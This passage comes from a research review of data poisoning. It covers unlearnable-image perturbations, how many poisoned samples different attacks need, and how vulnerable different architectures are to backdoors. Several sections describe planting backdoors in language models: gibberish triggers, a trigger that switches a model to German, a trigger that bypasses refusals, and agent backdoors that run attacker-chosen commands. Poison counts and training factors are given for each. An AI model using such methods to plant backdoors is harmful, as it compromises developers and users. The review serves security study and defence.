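at every position. The result is zero whatever the random start was, and it stays zero if every sign is reversed. The 2022 study built a network with one such filter per class. The network sets negative responses to zero, finds each filter's largest response anywhere in the image, and subtracts it from 1 to get the class score. The matching filter gives a score of 1 and the others give less. This network has only two layers with weights, and the researchers set all of them by hand. It classified 5,000 perturbations per class without an error.

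Setting weights by hand shows that a simple solution exists, but it doesn't show that training finds it. Shrinking the noise gives some indirect evidence that it does, because the filter's response to its own noise is zero whatever the noise's size. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the size of the perturbations, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose only from 11.75% to 14.28%. The same change to a class-wise pattern of 16 coloured squares, which a linear model can fit, raised accuracy from 15.75% to 47.35%.

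The 2023 study concludes that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable". What counts as simple then depends on the architecture and the training settings. Zhu and colleagues' results with class-wise random noise suggested the dependence on architecture. In the 2022 study, a ResNet-18 trained with class-wise random noise averaged 33.39% accuracy across nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, with a spread of 31.24 points. With autoregressive noise, it averaged 12.23%, with a spread of 1.22 points.

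Autoregressive noise also cut a vision transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, which surprised the noise's designers because they had aimed it at convolution. The transformer used patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each containing four complete 3 by 3 windows, so its first layer could have computed the same check within a patch. The experiment does not show that it did.

Liu and colleagues' version of the linear claim is about how the trained network behaves, so a perturbation that isn't linearly separable doesn't directly refute it. But by the argument about reversed signs, a network must compute something nonlinear to recognise autoregressive noise reliably. This noise was, however, the only exception among the eleven poisons, and its designers generated it from a rule instead of optimising it. Optimisation seems to usually find linear patterns, even though an attack can work without them.

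One weakness of the broader criterion is that, after an attack succeeds, someone can usually look for a small network that separates the perturbations and then call them simple. To predict which attacks will work, the criterion needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Useful features behind wrong answers

The second prediction is about what the network has learned, which test accuracy alone can't show. In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn the picture into a list of numbers called features (512 in a ResNet-18), and the last layer, a linear classifier, turns the features into class scores. A poisoned network may fail because its features contain little information about what is in the picture, or because its last layer uses them wrongly.

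Sandoval-Segura and colleagues separated these possibilities with *last-layer retraining*:

1. Train a network on poisoned images for 60 epochs and save its weights after each epoch.
2. Take one set of saved weights, discard the last layer and freeze the rest, so that further training cannot change the features.
3. Run 5,000 clean, labelled training images through the frozen layers and record their features.
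4. Fit a new last layer that predicts the labels from those features.
5. Measure accuracy on clean test images, then repeat from step 2 with the other saved weights and keep the best result.

The comparison needs a baseline because even an untrained network with random weights preserves some information about an image. A random ResNet-18 with a new last layer reached 35.97% accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy (%) on clean CIFAR-10 test images after retraining.

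| Training data for the frozen layers | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| NTGA | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
| Four coloured squares per class | 48.09 | 43.29 | 48.65 | 52.60 |
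| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70 | 39.63 | 52.02 | 56.04 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 43.31 | 40.86 | 58.22 | 50.95 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 41.02 | 39.13 | 40.59 | 49.10 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| One pixel plus class-wise error-minimising noise | 38.98 | 31.31 | 38.57 | 49.73 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

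The result is clearest for the adversarial examples, where all four networks gained more than 23 points over their random versions. The ResNet-18's retrained accuracy even improved during poisoned training, while its ordinary test accuracy fell below chance. This is probably because the network learns real image features under the wrong labels, so a new last layer only has to correct the labels.

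The result for autoregressive noise is less certain. The ResNet-18 gained almost 23 points, but the VGG-16 gained only 1.29, and GoogLeNet, also a convolutional network, did worse than with random weights. The vision transformer's entry matches its NTGA entry to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

For error-minimising noise, the defenders' claim is nearly true. In the ResNet-18, the four poisons that use this noise left features between 1.88 points worse and 5.05 points better than random ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reply that every poisoned ResNet-18 had a lower test loss after retraining than the random one. With the class-wise version, for instance, the loss was 2.037, compared with 2.379 for the random network. But the random network's loss is easy to beat, because a classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a lower loss, about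 2.303. The random network presumably did worse than that because its new last layer was too confident.

The vision transformer scored at least 7.5 points above its random version with every poison, whereas GoogLeNet scored below its own with five of the eleven. GoogLeNet had by far the best random features, so its baseline was harder to beat. Its lowest score after poisoned training, 36.32%, was still well above the 10% expected from guessing. In those five cases, poisoned training therefore made the features less useful than random ones but did not remove all information about the content.

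Recovery also varies with the dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples reached 87.06% accuracy after retraining, compared with 32.05% for random features. The three other poisons tested left features worse than random. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all four poisons left features better than random, but the best result was 23.30%, compared with 78.92% from training on clean data.

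All these figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the saved weights with the highest test accuracy. Retraining is a way to diagnose a poisoned network, not to repair it. In the 2022 study of autoregressive noise, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on only 5,000 clean images reached 81.01%, higher than any result in the table, so someone who has those images would do better to discard the poisoned network and train a new one.

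### Accuracy that rises before it collapses

Many networks trained on poisoned data do well on clean images for a while, which should not happen if they learn only the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded its highest and final accuracy on clean test images. With adversarial examples computed in 250 steps, accuracy peaked at 57.30% at epoch 8 and ended at 8.15%. With class-wise random noise, it fell from a peak of 66.58% to 11.64%. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy stayed low throughout, peaking at 33.77% and ending at 32.83%.

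The adversarial examples show that a network's features can survive even when its accuracy peaks early and later collapses. Ordinary accuracy falls while retrained accuracy rises, so the network still represents the content but misclassifies it. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, retraining works best on weights from the first epochs, which suggests that the features get worse as training continues. The 58.73% for autoregressive noise therefore describes the network early in training, not the finished network.

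Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, saw a similar sequence in a much simpler model. They trained a linear classifier with 12 inputs on artificial data with a class-wise shortcut, and its weights first approached the best solution and then drifted away. The classifier has no hidden layers, so an early rise can occur without a deep network learning useful features and then losing them.

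The comparison of 25 poisons also measures simplicity without using test accuracy, by how soon the training loss drops below 0.5. Networks that reached this threshold earlier generally had lower peak test accuracy. This fits the explanation that networks learn the pattern before the content, but it could also be because some patterns are too weak to predict the labels, so the network must learn from the photographs, which takes longer.

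Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show the relation in a scatter plot without a coefficient, and their own synthetic patterns fit it imperfectly. For class-wise noise made of coloured squares, networks generally learned the pattern faster when the image was divided into more squares. But the lowest peaks, about 24.5%, came with 4 and 16 squares, and the peak rose to 66.58% when every pixel was its own square. Smooth, low-frequency patterns fit better. As the researchers added frequencies, networks learned the patterns more slowly, and the most complex version had the highest peak, 75.96%. The comparison covers only a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In that setting, learning speed is a useful warning sign, but it isn't enough to determine which poisons will work.

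### How far "unlearnable" depends on the user

The experiments described so far all train a network from scratch to classify images. Someone who copies photographs from the web might instead use them for another task, or use them to further train a network that has already learned from other data. Recent work finds that poisoning often fails to protect the photographs in both cases.

Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, an image collection with labels for several tasks. One network learned to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide images into segments. Several poisons that ruin ordinary classifiers affected it about as little as random noise did. This partly fits the shortcut explanation, because a pattern that marks a class doesn't indicate how far away each point in the image is. But the poisons also failed at scene classification, where a class pattern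 should provide a shortcut. Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks and suggest that the perturbations may also be fragile. They conclude that shortcuts are only one cause of unlearnability.

They also propose a measure of unlearnability that doesn't rely on test accuracy. It is the number of layers in which small weight changes strongly affect the training loss, divided by the same number for a cleanly trained network. For error-minimising noise, the ratio was 0.187 in a ResNet-18 and 1.573 in a vision transformer, which they interpret as a sign that it is harder to prevent stronger models from learning. But the measure is a poor guide to useful learning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ratio exceeded 1 for five of six poisons, yet none of those five networks classified more than 5% of the test images correctly.

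The evidence on pretrained networks is more direct. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With error-minimising noise, its accuracy was 61.82%, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch and 84.10% for the pretrained network on clean data. With robust error-minimising noise, pretraining raised accuracy from 15.18% to 74.46%. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, which suggests that the pretrained features caused the gain.

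This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' report that a network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 generalised badly after further training on one-pixel data. The two studies used different poisons and different starting networks, so we can't tell which difference matters. Starting from a pretrained network can help a great deal, but it doesn't reliably protect against poisoning.

A poisoner can also design perturbations to work on pretrained networks. Li and colleagues used a pretrained surrogate to design perturbations called BAIT, so that adding the frog pattern to a picture of another class makes the surrogate classify it as a frog. The pattern has to override content that the network already recognises. On CIFAR-10, BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 20.77%, compared with 55.73% on clean data and 1% for guessing among the 100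 classes.

These results support a narrower claim than the one Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues proposed. When a network is trained from scratch to classify images, a planted pattern that it can easily detect, whether linear or not, often controls its decision. How much of the images' content the network still represents depends on the poison, the architecture and the stage of training. People who protect photographs this way therefore can't assume from a low test score that the network has learned nothing from them, and people who train on suspect data may find that a poisoned network's features aren't worth saving.

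## How many altered examples it takes

The number of altered examples an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal. Altering 90% of CIFAR-10 at random did not ruin a classifier trained on it, because the network learned enough about the images' content from the remaining 10%. But 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion weights, although they made up about one in every 620,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of its training text.

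### Availability poison loses to a little clean data

Yu and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture of poisoned and clean images. For comparison, they trained another network on the clean images alone. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean test images.

| Share of images poisoned | Clean images only | Clean + error-minimising noise | Clean + adversarial examples | Clean + synthetic noise |
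|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Synthetic noise makes the network's accuracy collapse when it covers every image, but leaving a tenth of the images clean was enough to prevent this. The network reached 85.7% accuracy, slightly better than with the clean tenth alone but well below the 94.69% it reaches on fully clean data. The noise therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit of training on the other 45,000 images.

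Yu and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective, which is largely true for someone who wants to stop others from benefiting from their photographs. But it fails to sabotage the classifier, because a planted pattern lowers the loss only on images that carry it. The network can reduce the loss on clean images only by learning what they show, and what it learns from them works on clean test images.

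Poisoning a whole class has a very different result. Yu and colleagues altered every image of one randomly chosen class with synthetic noise. The network then correctly classified only 2.7% of that class's clean test images, but 94.7% of those from the other nine classes. With five classes poisoned, the figures were 2.9% and 93.2%. Error-minimising noise had almost the same effect.

An accuracy of 2.7% is well below chance. If the poisoned class is frogs, every frog in the training data carries the pattern, so the network can learn that an image without the pattern is not a frog. That would explain why it misclassifies nearly all clean frogs.

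Poisoning one class means altering 5,000 images, and it lowers the average accuracy over all ten classes to 85.5%. Adding the same noise to 45,000 images from all classes lowers the average to almost the same level, 85.7%. The effect depends on the share of images poisoned within each class, which the share poisoned in the whole dataset may not reflect.

Yu and colleagues also poisoned the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace, a collection of face photographs. The network identified those 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test images, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. If each person had the same number of test images, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points. By the same reasoning as for CIFAR-10, including a few unaltered photographs of a protected person in the training data would probably weaken the protection considerably.

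### Inserting examples into a clean dataset

Outsiders usually can't alter a developer's existing data, but they may be able to add to it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied how much such additions can lower a classifier's overall accuracy. They trained one network to turn real images into poisoned ones, alternating its updates with those of a classifier that learned from the original and poisoned images together. They computed each update to the poisoning network from how a change in the poisoned images would change the classifier's weights, and so its loss on held-out clean images. They then trained a new classifier on the original data plus the final poisoned images.

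An optimised attack added 1,050 correctly labelled images to a training set of 35,000 CIFAR-10 images, an increase of 3%. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41%. Simply adding the same number of images with false labels lowered its accuracy by only 0.16 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the optimised attack lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points.

An outsider would probably do less damage, because Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data, architecture and training procedure. Their CIFAR-10 attack on the ResNet-18 also took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

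They also tested two older attacks on subsets of MNIST of different sizes, always inserting 3% poisoned examples. The attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned examples grew with it. This may be partly because these attacks compute their poisoned examples one at a time. Still, an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy seems to need to poison at least a constant share of the dataset as it grows.

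### Why a backdoor needs so few

A backdoor is easier to plant because the trigger rarely or never appears in clean data. If a language model learns from some documents to write gibberish after a certain phrase, it can still fit the ordinary documents, and adding more of them doesn't add examples that contradict the planted link.

Clean text can still weaken the link indirectly, because training on it changes the weights that store the link. An attacker may therefore need to add more poisoned examples as the amount of clean data grows.

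Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for balancing model size and data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

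Souly and colleagues poisoned training data to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares a constant count with a constant fraction. Its last row shows a hypothetical corpus far larger than any in the experiment.

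| Training corpus | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | about 312,500 |

If an attack takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed fraction of the dataset, a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert the same 250 documents without requiring them to insert more. A defender should therefore ask how many documents one outsider could place in the corpus, even if their share looks negligible.

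### How constant the count is

In the main comparison, model size and dataset size grew together. Larger models often need fewer examples to learn, which might have offset the diluting effect of more clean text. The extra runs with the two smaller models separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range of data.

Souly and colleagues also tested dilution over a wider range by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

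In this comparison, the researchers always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether thousands of extra refusals, the clean data most likely to counteract the attack, would have made the backdoor harder to plant.

A second experiment planted a backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

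Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* = 0.9<sup>β</sup>.

For a fixed success rate, β grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log *n*. At a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000, an increase of about 17%. Both numbers are below the measured range of 50 to 90, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas could fit the data, so this one is more useful for showing the trend than for predicting a count.

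The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the developer trains the model. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The order of the data also matters. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor.

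The number of poisoned examples in each batch also matters. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Poison rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success after the same number of poisoned examples. But when many of those examples were in the same batch, the model needed more of them. The researchers suggest that the model has to see poisoned examples in a certain number of separate training steps to learn the backdoor, and putting many in one batch uses them all in a single step. They don't expect a realistic attack to concentrate examples this way.

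### Harder behaviours and larger models

The experiment by Souly and colleagues makes poisoning of the largest models more plausible, but they do not claim that 250 documents can plant any behaviour in any model. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection. The experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make one of the largest models leak private data.

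Simple corrective training can remove some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that behaviour can't target it so precisely.

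In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behaviour, a backdoor that made a model that operates a computer run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied ordinary clean post-training. They gave each finished model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

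The attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest with the more effective of two trigger types. With the other type, it succeeded on only 10.5% even for the largest. The amount of poisoned data needed therefore depends on the model and the trigger as well as the behaviour.

A rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, nearly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried rates down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. The largest model's success rate was still above zero, a much weaker result than a reliable backdoor. Because all three models trained on equally large datasets, the study can't show whether the number of altered examples or their fraction of the data matters. It also doesn't extend the evidence to models with more than 13 billion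 weights.

Other recent work reports that a small number of poisoned examples is enough for simpler tasks. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%. That experiment varied the amount of poisoned data but not the amount of clean data, so it doesn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their fraction of the training set.

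### Excess capacity

Before these experiments, Manoj and Blum (2021) had proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a constant number of altered examples can be enough in a simplified setting. In that setting, the learner chooses a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, and the attacker adds examples that carry a trigger and a false label.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on pictures in which one corner pixel is always black, with a value of 0. That pixel adds 0 to the score whatever its weight, so clean pictures provide no information about the weight. If an attacker adds pictures with a white corner and a false label, the classifier can fit them by changing only that weight, which leaves its answers on clean pictures the same.

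Manoj and Blum call this kind of freedom *memorisation capacity*, the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. If the ordinary data occupy only *s* of *d* dimensions, a linear classifier's capacity is at least *d* − *s*. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the attacker's triggers can use at least one unit of this capacity, and impossible in their setting otherwise.

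A sufficient number of poisoned examples is on the order of

(VC + log(1/*p*)) / ε,

where *p* is the allowed probability that the attack fails and ε the allowed share of triggered inputs that it misses. VC stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model type can label in every possible way. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula. As clean data are added, the poison fraction can therefore shrink towards zero without stopping the attack.

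This matches Souly and colleagues' main result, including the failure with too few documents. But VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the formula gives a number far larger than 250. This doesn't contradict the result, because the formula gives a number that is sufficient and fewer may work, but it means the formula can't predict how many are actually needed.

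Manoj and Blum's theory also omits the training process. It assumes a learner that finds the best fit to all its data, with no learning rate and no forgetting of early examples. So it can't explain why the number of altered examples needed changes with the learning rate, or why training on clean data weakens a backdoor.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A different theory seems to contradict the constant count. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how many poisoned examples even the best possible defence could tolerate. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably classify a particular input. For a training set of *N* examples, the conjectured limit is *N*/*n*, up to a constant factor. Beyond that limit, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed, and who can insert and remove examples,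 could make the prediction for that input no better than a guess.

The intuition is that if *N*/*n* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* will contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs *n* examples can't count on all of them being clean. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks but not in general.

In one of these tasks, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to find the label for each of *k* groups. This takes on the order of *k* examples, so the limit is about *N*/*k*. For CIFAR-10, that would be 50,000/10 = 5,000 images, the size of one class. A real network must also learn which images belong together, so its limit should be lower.

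Yu and colleagues' network nevertheless tolerated 45,000 poisoned images. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns the strongest attack on one chosen input. They spread the noise over all classes, kept the labels correct and left 5,000 images clean. When they concentrated the noise on one class, 5,000 altered images were enough to destroy accuracy on that class.

The conjecture is also a poor guide to attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that each test input may require different poisoned examples, and a single set may not be able to affect them all. This fits Lu and colleagues' results, where inserting 3% poisoned data lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.54 points.

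The backdoor results of Souly and colleagues are compatible with the *N*/*n* limit, even though that limit grows with the dataset. If *n* stays the same, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens should raise the limit about 22 times, yet 250 documents succeeded in both cases. But *N*/*n* is an upper limit on the poison that the best defence can tolerate, and Souly and colleagues used ordinary training without a defence, which may tolerate far less.

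The missing counterexamples may explain why it tolerates so little. Wang and colleagues also prove the conjecture for a task in which the learner must memorise a label for each of *m* unrelated inputs. The learner needs on the order of *m* examples, so the limit is about *N*/*m*, the average number of times each input appears in the training data. In effect, the attacker has to outnumber the clean copies of one input. The number of clean copies grows with the dataset for most inputs, but it stays at zero for a trigger that never occurs in clean data, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the link.

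This reconciles the conjecture with a near-constant count, but it goes beyond what Wang and colleagues proved. They assume a task in which all inputs are equally common and unrelated. A language model can generalise, and might learn from ordinary text that a strange phrase shouldn't change its answer. A defence that used this might tolerate more poison as the amount of clean data grows.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that other factors matter. Their more effective trigger can occur in ordinary text, while the weaker one does not. If only counterexamples mattered, the weaker trigger should have worked at least as well. However, the tests presented the two triggers differently, so the comparison isn't clean. A direct test would add clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger. If missing counterexamples explain the constant count, the number of poisoned documents needed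 should rise with the number of these added documents, but hardly at all with the amount of other clean text.

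## How image architectures compare

The choice of architecture makes little difference when every training image carries a shortcut, because convolutional networks and transformers both usually fail on clean images. Networks differ more when only a few training images carry a backdoor. In a comparison of seven networks, the average attack success rate ranged from 26.0% to 59.9%. It is unclear how much of that range is due to architecture, because the networks' pretraining may have differed and the researchers retrained only the last layer.

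### A shortcut in every image

In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained six networks on the one-pixel version of CIFAR-10. LeNet-5 is a small, early convolutional network, and CVT-7-4 and CCT-7-3×1 are compact vision transformers. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean test images. The last column gives results for error-minimising noise, which the researchers computed with a ResNet-18.

| Network | Clean training data | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
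|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27 | 22.19 | 26.98 |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46 | 18.21 | 27.60 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98 | 17.95 | 27.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10 | 11.45 | 23.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08 | 12.76 | 23.96 |

Networks that are more accurate after training on clean data are less accurate after training on the pixel-poisoned images. The only exception is DenseNet-121, which ends slightly below WideResNet-28-10. LeNet-5 has the highest accuracy after poisoning, but 22.19% is still too low for practical use.

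The two transformers score a few points higher than the larger convolutional networks, but differences of this size also occur within a single architecture. Wu and colleagues trained six WideResNets that differed only in width, from 0.37 million to 145.84 million weights. From smallest to largest, their accuracies were 21.20%, 14.74%, 21.75%, 18.01%, 15.36% and 18.04%. Accuracy showed no trend with size, so making the network larger did not help it avoid the shortcut. The accuracies varied by 7.01 points, slightly more than the gap between the better transformer and DenseNet-121.

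Yu and colleagues compared four convolutional networks on their synthetic, linearly separable noise. Each entry gives two accuracies (%) on clean test images, the first after training on clean data and the second after training on the noisy data.

| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.4 → 18.1 | 96.2 → 8.0 | 96.4 → 7.8 | 96.7 → 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 28.3 | 94.7 → 13.5 | 94.8 → 14.9 | 95.0 → 10.6 |
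| CIFAR-100 | 67.5 → 10.9 | 74.8 → 9.0 | 75.2 → 8.4 | 76.5 → 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 79.1 → 10.7 | 79.7 → 11.0 | 82.4 → 10.8 | 82.9 → 14.7 |

Every network lost at least 56 percentage points of accuracy on every dataset. VGG-11 kept the most accuracy on the three sets of small images but the least on ImageNet, where DenseNet-121 did best. The one-pixel shortcut gave similar results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 9.68% for ResNet-18, 10.38% for ResNet-50 and 11.48% for DenseNet-121. On both ImageNet subsets, the networks stayed well above the 1% expected from guessing, so they still learned something about the content of the images.

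Neither the pixel nor the synthetic noise requires a surrogate model, so a match between surrogate and victim can't explain these failures. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results with a linear surrogate support the same conclusion.

One exception is DenseNet-121, which largely withstood the class-wise random noise that severely reduced the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-18. But it did worst with the one-pixel shortcut, so resistance to one shortcut doesn't imply resistance to another.

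The surrogate, the network used to generate the noise, can distort such comparisons. Error-minimising noise computed with a ResNet-18 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.58%, while the five other networks kept between 23.72% and 27.60%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise contains features specific to the network that generated it. ResNet-18 scored 4.11 points above DenseNet-121 with the one-pixel shortcut, but 4.14 points below it with this noise. The reversal fits their explanation, although the WideResNet results show that differences of a few points can also arise without a surrogate.

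### A backdoor in a few images

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) reports the wider range of results. It compares three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), ResMLP, and ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. It also includes CaiT, a vision transformer with extra attention layers at the end that gather information for the classification, and PatchConv, a convolutional network that uses attention instead of averaging in its last step.

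For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, the attack is meant to make the network classify triggered images of a source class as a target class, for example hot dogs as toyshops. The researchers added 600 poisoned images per pair. These make up only 0.05% of the dataset but nearly a third of the images labelled as the target class, since an ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images on average.

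They used three attacks:

- **BadNets** pastes a visible patch onto source images and labels them as the target class.
- **The hidden-trigger attack** keeps the patch out of the training data. It takes a correctly labelled image *t* of the target class and a source image *s* with the patch pasted on, then looks for an image *z* that minimises ‖φ(*z*) − φ(*s*)‖², where φ stands for the features that a network computes. No pixel value of *z* may differ from *t* by more than a small limit. The result looks like *t*, but the network represents it much like the patched image.
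- **WaNet** slightly warps the whole image and labels it as the target class.

The table gives attack success rates (%), averaged over the ten pairs, and accuracy (%) before poisoning.

| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | 74.78 | 27.00 | 23.20 | 27.80 | 26.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.88 | 52.40 | 34.80 | 32.22 | 39.80 |
| PatchConv | 82.13 | 46.20 | 38.40 | 35.40 | 40.00 |
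| ResNet-18 | 66.73 | 56.20 | 41.80 | 26.00 | 41.33 |
| VGG16 | 71.58 | 63.00 | 55.00 | 12.80 | 43.60 |
| ViT-Base | 79.05 | 69.60 | 61.40 | 41.80 | 57.60 |
| CaiT | 82.31 | 68.67 | 81.60 | 29.30 | 59.85 |

The paper's abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture, but the body calls CaiT slightly less robust, and CaiT has the higher average vulnerability. That difference comes entirely from the hidden-trigger attack, since ViT-Base is more vulnerable to the other two attacks.

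The abstract also calls ResMLP the most robust network. This is true on average and for both patch-based attacks, but WaNet succeeds less often against VGG16 and ResNet-18 than against ResMLP. VGG16 is the third most vulnerable network to BadNets and the least vulnerable to WaNet, so its average is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to either attack.

The difference between ViT-Base and the four convolutional networks is more consistent. Every attack succeeded more often against ViT-Base than against any of the four, including PatchConv. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, lists hidden-trigger results for ten pairs of classes. Success ranged from 32% to 84% for ViT-Base and from 6% to 60% for ResNet-50, with ViT-Base more vulnerable on nine pairs and tied on one. PatchConv and ResNet-50 were each more vulnerable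 than the other on five pairs, so the 3.6-point difference between their averages is weak evidence that either is safer.

In the WaNet column, ResMLP's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 74.78% before the attack to 77.81% after it, and ViT-Base's rose from 79.05% to 80.78%. Poisoning shouldn't improve a classifier, so something else may also have changed between the runs, which is a reason for caution about the column.

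### Replacing attention

The low attack success rates for ResMLP and the high ones for ViT-Base and CaiT suggest that attention makes a network more vulnerable, but these networks also differ in other ways. Subramanya and colleagues therefore took a smaller vision transformer, ViT-Small, and replaced its self-attention layers with the layers that ResMLP uses to mix patches. They kept its other components, such as normalisation and each patch's position information, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet.

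| | With attention | With MLP layers | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets success | 69.0% | 54.4% | 21% |
| Hidden-trigger success | 56.2% | 37.4% | 33% |
| WaNet success | 27.4% | 20.4% | 26% |
| Average success | 50.9% | 37.4% | 26% |
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 72.7% | 7% |

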